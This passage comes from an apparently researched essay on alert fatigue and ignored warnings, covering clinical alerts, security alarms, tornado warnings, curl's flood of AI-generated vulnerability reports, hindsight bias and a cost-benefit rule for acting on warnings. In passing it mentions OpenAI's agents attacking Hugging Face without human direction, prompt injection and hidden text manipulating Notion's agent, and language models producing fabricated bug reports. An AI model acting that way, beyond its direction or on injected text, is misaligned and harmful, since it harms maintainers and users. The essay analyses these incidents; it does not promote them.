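| Before the growth | 10,000 | 100 | 585 | 15% | 90 |
| Tenfold, same quality | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5,850 | 15% | 90 |
| Tenfold, all the extra reports unimportant | 100,000 | 100 | 5,085 | 1.8% | 10 |
| Tenfold, same quality, hurried triage | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,600 | 6.6% | 39 |

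If the new reports are as good as the old ones, the engineers find as many serious flaws as before but miss 910 instead of 10. If all the extra reports are unimportant, they find about 10 of the same 100 serious flaws. In the last row, the triage team has less time for each report and makes more mistakes, flagging 70% of the serious reports and 10% of the rest. The engineers find fewer serious flaws than before the growth, although people are reporting ten times as many. A real team would start with the reports that looked worst, which helps as long as it can tell which ones are serious.

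Only the last row describes alert fatigue, in which people respond less well. One possible cause is overload, when people have more to take in than they can judge properly in the time available. Another is learned distrust, when people have found most earlier warnings unimportant and take the next one less seriously. An overloaded person would probably respond well to the same warning on a quiet day, but a distrustful person would not.

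### Doctors and their alerts

Hospitals have some of the best measurements of alert fatigue, because medical-records software logs every alert and how the clinician responded. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used such logs to study 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The software gave them reminders about recommended care, such as a flu shot that was due, and alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

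Clinicians who received more than about three reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 27%. After adjusting for how sick the patients were and other differences, Ancker and colleagues estimated that each additional reminder per visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30%, for example from 20% to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

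The researchers also tested for desensitization, in which people stop responding to an alert as they get used to it. If this were happening, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder less often over time. Only one of the six new reminders with enough data followed that pattern. It was for flu shots, and many patients seen late in the season had probably already gotten one elsewhere.

These results support overload more than learned distrust as the explanation, and they suggest that the burden of each visit matters more than the length of the working day. But the finding on repeats could fit either explanation. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time had an 88% chance of dismissing a repeat, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. They may have learned that repeats were useless, or they may just have made up their minds about that patient. The test of new reminders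 could also have missed distrust that formed earlier, because the clinicians were already receiving thousands of alerts a year from the same software. The study was also observational, so patients who set off many reminders may have been harder to treat in ways the records did not capture. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

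Reviews of drug alerts show how often clinicians override them, but not how often fatigue is the reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates from 46% to 96% across 23 studies. For alerts about drug interactions alone, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) found an average override rate of about 80%. It also found that studies had no consistent measure of alert fatigue, and that only five of the 44 it reviewed examined patient outcomes.

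Many of these overrides were sensible. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who dismissed interaction alerts most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest included overrides of alerts about drug combinations that put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29% to 100%, so a high override rate could mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software is producing bad ones.

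People can ignore many alerts and still respond to the most serious ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that, at one hospital, reminders stopped 1% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. Mandatory alerts made up less than 3% of all alerts. A mandatory alert may leave a doctor little choice, so some of the difference could come from how the software works rather than from what doctors notice.

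### Security analysts and false alarms

Security analysts have to decide whether an alarm means someone is attacking their network. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that software at one security center produced 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, or nearly 79,000 a day. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 analysts and interviewed 21 at seven centers for *99% False Positives* (2022). In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is an estimate by one analyst, who added that his team still had to look at every alarm.

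Most of the alarms that analysts called false were what one of them called "benign triggers". The tool correctly detects something, but the organization has a legitimate reason for it, such as an old version of Java that it has chosen to keep. One analyst's customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table of data, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection. The analysts couldn't turn off the alarm because a real attack might use the same words.

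An analyst in that position may trust the tool's alarms to be accurate and still learn that they rarely matter. This could help explain a disagreement in the research. Alahmadi and colleagues note that in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem. Analysts who count only a tool's mistakes as false positives would report far fewer than those who count every alarm that turned out not to matter.

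The best-known case in the study is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. The company had recently installed a $1.6 million system, which detected the thieves' software. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the software automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been skeptical of the new system, and say that many centers avoid automatic responses because they have seen so many false alarms. This suggests distrust of the alarms, but they don't say how many others the Minneapolis team had that day, so overload is also possible.

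Distrust can make alerts less tiring. One hospital worker interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts there were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". Even if that hospital sent very few alerts, it would have trouble getting staff's attention with a good one.

### Do false alarms make people ignore real ones?

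People may stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Tornado warnings offer a way to check this, because forecasters record whether a tornado followed each one. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings with no tornado. They found that, other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

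Other researchers have found little or no effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). Neither the actual false-alarm ratio in a person's county nor the number of warnings issued there predicted whether people said they took shelter. People's estimates of the ratio also had no correlation with the real one, which is a problem for the cry-wolf explanation if it requires people to know how often warnings are false. But Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), also found that people didn't know the real ratio, yet took less protective action in counties where it was higher, so experience with false alarms may affect what people do even if they can't estimate how common they are.

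Simmons and Sutter use the better outcome measure, because deaths and injuries don't depend on people describing their own behavior accurately. But places with many false alarms may also differ in ways a statistical model does not capture. False alarms probably do some harm, though even the highest estimate falls far short of everyone ignoring the siren. A security analyst may see more alarms in a morning than a household gets tornado warnings in a lifetime, so false alarms could affect analysts more, but the tornado studies can't show whether they do.

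### How curl's reports went from false to true

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data, have faced both problems in turn. Curl has many billions of installations and a small security team. Daniel Stenberg, the project's lead developer, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that the team had seven members, received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour.

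By 2025, curl was receiving large numbers of reports written by language models, many of them about flaws that did not exist. Stenberg's slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine a report in which the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. The share of reports that the team confirmed fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian article *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), so the team had to examine more than 20 reports for every real vulnerability, up from six or seven.

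Stenberg tried several remedies, according to LWN, a Linux news site. He added a form that asked people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. In January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty.

The reports later improved. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, says that after curl returned to its old reporting platform in March, the number of reports doubled again, but the share that were confirmed recovered to about 15% or 16%. Stenberg, who posts as bagder, told a reader that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed", which suggests that ending the bounty was not the cause.

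Accurate reports created a different problem, because they take longer to assess. Curl received 18 reports in 24 hours in May, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of May 18, 2026. *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Stenberg puts the rate at four to five times that of 2024. In July, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports to give its maintainers a rest. By October it was getting about 10 a day for days at a time, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. He says each one takes hours to days. If each took only half a working day on average, 70 reports a week would occupy seven people full time.

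Two days earlier, Stenberg (2026) had written in *ignore the slop* that false AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, yet people were still advising him to ignore anything written with AI. The maintainers, who read the reports, had adjusted their opinion. Their problem in October was having more reports than they could handle.

In response, curl's maintainers have asked people since October 26 to post reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) concedes that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. He accepts the risk because more than 90% of reports in recent years fell below high severity, and the maintainers were close to the limit of what they could handle.

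Curl has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. In early November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had joined voluntarily, sent it 45 reports of vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not even bugs, and found one completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have introduced the flaw it described. Some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. NASA also changed a safety standard under pressure, for its O-rings, but curl announced its change and applied it to problems it thought unlikely to hurt anyone.

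The team still acted on a serious warning despite the flood of reports. In October, one report described what Stenberg called "a rather significant flaw", and the team released the next version of curl a few weeks early to fix it, along with 21 lesser vulnerabilities. The team had rated only two flaws as high severity since 2021. If the report had arrived during the July break, it might have waited for weeks.

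### A hundred thousand flaws

Curl's experience is part of a much wider increase. By November 13, 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published since January, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was slightly lower, but both were about double the 48,150 recorded in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of what the firm was seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. Part of the longer-term growth comes from allowing more organizations to add entries to the public catalog, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks these statistics.

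VulnCheck found that the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar figure for flaws that AI had found. At a steady 1.4%, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 instead of 670. Attackers may also exploit some of the newer flaws later. For the people who install the fixes, the odds are close to the 1% in the example at the start of this section, except that nobody tells them which flaws attackers will exploit.

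They may also have very little time to find out. More than 100 of the flaws published in November were in OpenEMR, a free medical-records program that an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers use. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of the program, and *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers targeted eight flaws, five of them within 24 hours of their entry in the catalog. None of the eight was on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which many organizations use to decide what to fix first. VulnCheck sells this kind of information, so it benefits from showing that the official list is incomplete, though anyone can check the list.

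Reports can also arrive faster than maintainers can repair the flaws. About two weeks after the email from Anthropic's scanner, curl had yet to fix 11 of the 41 real problems in it, according to Stenberg. Many other people are sending maintainers reports too. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 published vulnerabilities by November 9, only about 0.5% of the year's total. Maintainers with a backlog may still be paying attention, because a team can read every report carefully and still fix only a few, as in the second row of the table. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reprints an abstract by the policy specialist Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments and companies to invest in automated repair for this reason.

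### Can fatigue explain a neglected research warning?

Someone who receives a paper or private email about a new kind of weakness has not already dismissed the same message many times, so the clinical findings on repeated reminders don't apply. Fatigue explains little in the best-documented AI cases. OpenAI answered Preamble's first email promptly, and some of the other warnings came from the organizations' own staff. The engineers who dismissed attacks on machine learning doubted that anyone could or would carry them out, and didn't complain that they had heard too many warnings.

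Even a rare warning can be overlooked when it arrives in the same inbox as hundreds of routine reports. In Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, the signals about Hawaii were similarly mixed in with many others. Someone who discovered an entirely new type of attack on curl in July 2026 would have found the reporting form closed, just as someone with a trivial bug would. The automated reply that xAI sent to a researcher who reported a serious jailbreak could be explained by an overloaded team, a narrow scope rule or indifference. Outsiders can't tell which, because companies rarely publish how many reports they receive. OpenAI also has not said how many other alerts its staff were handling when they let a test continue on June 27, 2026.

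Distrust can also spread from one kind of message to another. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, describes security staff who dismiss AI companies' reports of real attacks as marketing because of their years of dealing with security vendors. Forrester offers this as an opinion and gives no figures. If Forrester is right, security staff may doubt a researcher's first warning because of other people's sales material.

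Sorting reports by severity protects rare warnings about familiar dangers better than those about unfamiliar ones. Curl's team recognized the serious report in October because it described a kind of danger the project already had a category for. When Preamble wrote to OpenAI in May 2022, prompt injection had no agreed name, no severity rating and no known victims. A triage team under pressure looks first for known dangers, so reports about dangers that nobody has classified yet are among those it is most likely to put aside.

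## When was it reasonable not to act?

A triage team that puts a strange report aside may be making a good decision. Most reports describe nothing serious, every repair takes engineers away from other work, and a fix that weakens the product leaves its users worse off every day. People who ignored a warning that later proved right may have weighed all of this correctly and been unlucky. Judging them fairly requires working out what they knew at the time, which is difficult for anyone who knows what happened next.

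### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this difficulty in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reprinted in 2003. He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of them that sentence was false.

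Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance, compared with 21% among those who didn't know the outcome. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered several events and groups of students, people found an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students told of a British victory rated the relevance of the officers' learning caution after early defeats at 5.8 out of 7, while those told of a Gurkha victory rated it at 4.1.

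Some of this could be sensible learning, because an outcome is evidence about the events that led to it. Fischhoff therefore asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher than uninformed students did, so they either didn't notice its influence or couldn't set it aside. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff later wrote in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor had strongly influenced his work.

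Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success, with 890 participants, repeated the version in which people try to ignore the outcome, as a fair critic of a past decision must. The size of the effect is uncertain, but critics have good reason to guard against it. Anyone who reads Preamble's May 2022 email today knows about the four years of attacks that followed. An OpenAI engineer who read it at the time did not have that knowledge and saw a trick that made a text generator stop following its instructions.

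### The warnings nobody remembers

Hindsight bias affects how people judge the cases they study, but a separate problem affects which cases they study. Suppose that AI companies receive 1,000 specific warnings in a year, and 20 describe a weakness that will cause serious harm unless somebody fixes it. The companies act on 100 warnings, including 10 of the dangerous ones, and ignore the other 900. They missed half of the real dangers, but they sorted the warnings fairly well, since 10% of the warnings they acted on were dangerous, compared with 1.1% of those they ignored. A historian who studies the ten resulting disasters finds an ignored warning before every one, which looks damning. The historian cannot see how well the companies sorted the warnings, because nobody wrote a history of the 890 ignored warnings that led to no harm.

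The European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings*, had this selection problem because every case was a real danger that governments had been slow to address. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013).

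A case counted as a real false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the danger did not exist. The evidence came first from reviews by international scientific bodies, then from national reviews, and from journal articles if there were no reviews. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

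| Classification | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | About a third | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | About a third | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| No regulator acted | Part of the remaining third | The measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several dangers | Part of the remaining third | Nuclear power |
| Removing one danger would create another | Part of the remaining third | Nitrites in cured meat |
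| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn disease |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them should not prevent precaution. Their sample can't support such a broad conclusion. Most of the 88 cases came from four works that listed supposed overreactions, so the result shows how often those works were right, not how often warnings are false. The rules also make false alarms hard to find, because they don't count unsettled cases or scares that regulators rightly resisted as false alarms. Regulators resisted the false claim about the vaccine, but it still led many British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that others might classify the cases differently.

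False alarms are much more common in security reports, as curl's flood of false reports in 2025 showed. Regulators can still have a low rate of false alarms, because they usually act only after long deliberation, while anyone can send a report to a software project. But if regulators almost never act on a false alarm, they may be demanding too much evidence.

### How likely must the harm be?

A simple rule shows how much evidence is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a weakness causes serious harm if nobody fixes it, $L$ the size of the loss, $e$ the share of the loss that a fix would prevent, and $C$ the cost of the fix. Acting pays when

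$$p \times L \times e > C$$

Suppose a fix costs \$200,000 and would prevent 80% of a \$50 million loss. The break-even probability is

$$p^* = \frac{C}{L \times e} = \frac{200{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000 \times 0.8} = 0.005$$

or 0.5%. If a company acted on many warnings just above that level, about 199 out of 200 would come to nothing, and it would still have been right to act on all of them. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published vulnerabilities, which is well above 0.5%, but few of those flaws could cost anyone $50 million. The rule also shows why a poor fix can justify waiting. If the only available fix would prevent a tenth of the loss, the break-even probability rises to 4%.

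If the company bore only a tenth of the loss and its customers or strangers bore the rest, the company's break-even probability would rise from 0.5% to 5%.

| Probability of harm | Expected saving for everyone | Expected saving for the company | Result if the company considers only itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $80,000 | $8,000 | It rightly does nothing |
| 2% | $800,000 | $80,000 | It does nothing, and others pay |
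| 10% | $4 million | $400,000 | It fixes the flaw |

A company that does nothing at 0.2% has judged soundly. At 2%, its managers may have done the same arithmetic just as carefully, but they have passed a cost to other people. An outsider can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the company would still have done nothing if it had to pay for the whole loss. The same test applies to the burden of the fix, which fell largely on users in the case of PyTorch's safe mode.

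Nobody knows the probability of harm from a new kind of attack, and a manager who wants to ship can always choose a low number. Often the company can pay to learn more, and failing to do so can be a mistake even when it is reasonable not to fix the flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reported flaw exists in its product, and a 3% chance of harm if it does. The overall probability of harm is 0.3%, too low to justify a \$200,000 fix. But a \$5,000 test could show whether the flaw is there. If it is, the expected saving is \$1.2 million, or \$1 million after paying for the fix. A 10% chance of gaining \$1 million is worth \$100,000, far more than the test costs.

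The answer can also change with the product, as it did for prompt injection once assistants could read customers' mail.

### A reasonable false alarm

The same rule can justify acting on a warning that proved false. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. The US government committed $135 million to vaccines and inoculated 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and some people died because of the program.

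The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States \$3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending \$135 million made sense if the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7%. This leaves out the harm done by the vaccine, which would raise the threshold. But officials believed that a major epidemic had followed every new strain, so they had reason to think the probability was much higher. Hansen and Tickner agree that even in hindsight the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong.

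One adviser suggested a middle course, which was to produce the vaccine and store it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. According to some experts, the head of the government's disease-control center and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long.

### Users who ignore security advice

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research applied similar arithmetic to ordinary computer users in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). He argued that users were being rational when they chose weak passwords and ignored warnings, though experts often call them lazy for it. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up. The average user loses six minutes a year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does.

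He found that much real advice failed this test. If Americans spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud, that time would be worth about 100 times the total losses from such fraud. As far as he could determine, every warning that users saw about a website's security certificate was a false alarm. US banks also covered nearly all losses from online theft, so users who followed the advice were mostly saving the banks money.

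This is a good defense of users but a poor one for vendors, because a user has to repeat the effort every day, while a vendor can often fix a flaw once for millions of people. Herley also admits that data on the frequency and severity of attacks were scarce, and his argument depends on the average loss being small. That assumption doesn't fit employees with access to other people's money, such as the two at Binance who downloaded malicious software.

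AI assistants could also increase how much ordinary users stand to lose. Approving an assistant's actions for one minute a day takes about six hours a year, worth roughly \$88 at the wage Herley used. That is too much time to spend preventing a 1% chance of losing ten hours, but it is worthwhile if it prevents a 1% chance of losing \$20,000 that no bank will refund. Users can't easily tell which risk they face, so the company that sells the assistant is better placed to choose safe defaults.

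### Do real attackers use the research?

Companies had a similar argument for ignoring academic attacks on machine learning. Criminals choose the cheapest method that works, which rarely involves subtle mathematics. CSET's judgment in the early 2020s that such attacks were brittle fits this argument. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) made the fullest case that researchers had been studying the wrong threat. Many academic attacks follow a classifier's gradient to find the most effective changes to an input. The paper argued that real attackers use simple tactics, so security staff reasonably put other problems first.

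The team looked for counterexamples in a public database of AI incidents and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose software used deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

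Apruzzese and colleagues also described Facebook's spam detection, in which an attacker has to get past several layers, some of them designed to stop the repeated queries that many academic attacks need. They found that researchers measured the cost of attacks badly. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human labor. Researchers usually counted queries instead. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first.

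This evidence is useful, but it can miss successful attacks. The 9,000 pages were ones the detector could not classify confidently. A highly successful attack would have made it misclassify a page with high confidence, so that page might not have been in the sample. Incident databases also miss attacks that nobody notices. The team could not establish whether real attackers compute gradients, and wrote in its slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

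Later researchers have both extended and challenged the argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) applied it to software that watches networks for intruders, especially when the models keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats, relying on Apruzzese's work, that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It adds that outsiders normally can't see or query such a system. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) counters that an attacker could avoid computing gradients by changing a file at random, keeping the changes that help, and repeating. The researchers assume that this would resemble their own gradient attack, but a random search may take many more attempts.

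The attacks of 2025 and 2026 support the claim about simple tactics but give companies less reason to be reassured by it. The Binance hackers' sham job interview and the hidden text that manipulated Notion's agent both worked without gradients, but the Notion attack targeted the model itself. Prompt injection let attackers exploit a model with as little effort as their older tricks required.

AI has also changed the cost of carrying out an attack, which Apruzzese and colleagues said researchers had overlooked. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any human directing them. An attack that takes a skilled person weeks may be too expensive for a criminal, but it could become practical when software does most of the work. A company that dismissed an attack method in 2022 because it needed too much labor would have to reconsider that decision.

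### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

OpenAI gave one of the best-known AI warnings that people later called exaggerated. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would misuse the full one. According to CSET, larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the staged release left time to study the risks and benefits of each size.

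Many academic researchers thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had also released a language model in stages.

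When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But in a survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version, so holding back the full model did little good.

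The GPT-2 warning looks like a false alarm about that model, but it was an early warning about language models in general. OpenAI wrote in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow. Jack Clark, its policy director at the time, looked back on the episode in *Import AI 375* (2024). In a passage quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark writes that well-founded forecasts of AI harm eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely. He considers this a serious problem when people use imagined future risks to justify policy today.

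The decision rule helps explain why people still disagree about OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2. The delay did little harm, since researchers had smaller versions to study and waited only nine months for the full one. But it probably prevented little misuse, because withholding a model that others can rebuild mainly delays access to it. Several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 wholly or in part, and one of them announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI.

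OpenAI later agreed in part with its critics. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* used GPT-2 as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which was the approach it now recommended. Nolan quotes him as worrying that the company was setting a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act". Brundage is right about the burden of proof, because a precaution as minor as a nine-month delay can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, as long as the delay would prevent some of the harm.

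OpenAI's practice in 2026 was closer to Brundage's view than its 2025 essay suggests. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, then restored access to a limited group.

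## What makes people act on a warning?

Researchers have tested which warnings get a response by writing to thousands of people about flaws in their websites and networks. They send different groups different messages and later check how many people in each group have fixed the flaw. A control group gets no message, because people fix some flaws without any warning.

### Warnings sent by the thousand

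*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) studied websites that were spreading malware, using reports people submitted to the anti-malware group StopBadware in the fall of 2011. One day after a detailed notice went out, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% of those whose owners had heard nothing. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. A notice with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as no notice, and a second notice from another sender didn't help. An owner who learns only that a site is infected still has to find the infection, and can't easily tell whether a stranger's warning is right.

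For *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues warned network operators about three problems: industrial equipment that anyone on the internet could reach, firewalls that left a gap for newer internet addresses, and servers that attackers were using to flood victims with traffic. Detailed emails sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best. After two weeks, the share of these contacts who had fixed at least some of their industrial equipment was three times as high as in the control group. For firewalls, the share was 2.4 times as high, but the researchers had to warn everyone about that flaw, so they could compare the results only with the weeks before the emails. No message made a clear difference for the servers used in attacks, possibly because their operators had heard about the problem many times.

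Even the best message led at most 18% of contacts to act, about 11 percentage points more than acted without a warning. Between 86% and 93% of contacts, depending on the problem, sent no reply, not even an automatic one. Most of the effect came within a few days, and operators who acted often fixed only some of their machines. A second email a month later had no effect. Some messages linked to a page with full instructions, but fewer than 40% of the contacts who opened it then fixed anything, so better information alone would not have been enough for many of them.

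*Hey, You Have a Problem*, by Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, describes a similar experiment that began in January 2016 with 44,790 vulnerable websites. All but 925 ran WordPress, a program for building websites, and had flaws that a free update would fix. The other 925 had flaws that the researchers had found themselves and that the owners probably didn't know about. The team divided the sites into five equal groups. For the first group, it wrote to standard addresses such as "webmaster"; for the second, to the registered owners; for the third, to the hosting companies; and for the fourth, to national computer emergency teams and similar bodies. The fifth was the control group.

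About a month later, 25% to 27% of the WordPress sites in the warned groups were safe, but so were 23% in the control group, largely because of routine updates. The warnings made more difference for the newly discovered flaws, which owners fixed on 9% to 17% of warned sites and 2% of the others.

Recipients opened only 5.8% of the 35,832 reports. When they did open one, a repair followed about 40% of the time. Multiplying the two gives the share of warnings that someone both read and followed with a repair:

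$$0.058 \times 0.40 \approx 0.023$$

That 2.3% is close to the gap of about 2.5 percentage points between warned and unwarned WordPress sites. The match is partly luck, since some readers would have updated their sites anyway. But the calculation shows that most warnings failed before anyone could judge them. For half of the WordPress sites in the standard-address group, every email bounced. The five hosting companies with the most affected sites never opened a report, and neither did ten of the 18 national teams that responded.

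In *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries about what happens to such reports. Most said they handled them routinely. The firms removed phishing pages and malware, but thought it was the customer's problem to fix the flaw that had let the attacker in. Customers paid low fees and attackers broke into many sites every day, so the firms had little reason to do more. The engineers who left AI security to another team reasoned in much the same way.

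### Letters and legal risk

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied 4,754 websites with German owners. The sites used Google Analytics, which records visitors' behavior, without turning on a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. A German court had recently ruled that this broke privacy law. By the end of the study, 56.6% of owners who received a message had corrected the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

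The researchers randomly varied how the message arrived, who sent it and how it described the problem. The table shows the share of owners who had acted about a month after the first message.

| What varied | Version | Share who acted |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Letter | 44% |
| | Email | 34% |
| Sender | University law group | 45% |
| | Private citizen | 40% |
| | University computer science group | 39% |
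| Description | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 50% |
| | Breach of the law | 43% |
| | Harm to visitors' privacy | 30% |

How the warning described the consequences mattered most. The flaw and the repair were the same in every case, but owners were much more likely to act when told they could be fined than when told their visitors could lose privacy. This supports the earlier argument that a company will put off a repair when other people bear most of the loss.

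The conditions were also unusually good. German law makes most website owners publish their contact details, and the researchers collected the addresses by hand, so only 3.5% of the first emails bounced. The fix was simple, and nearly half of the owners used a free tool to check that they had made it correctly. Many owners had not known about the problem. About a fifth of those who answered a survey didn't know that their site used Google Analytics.

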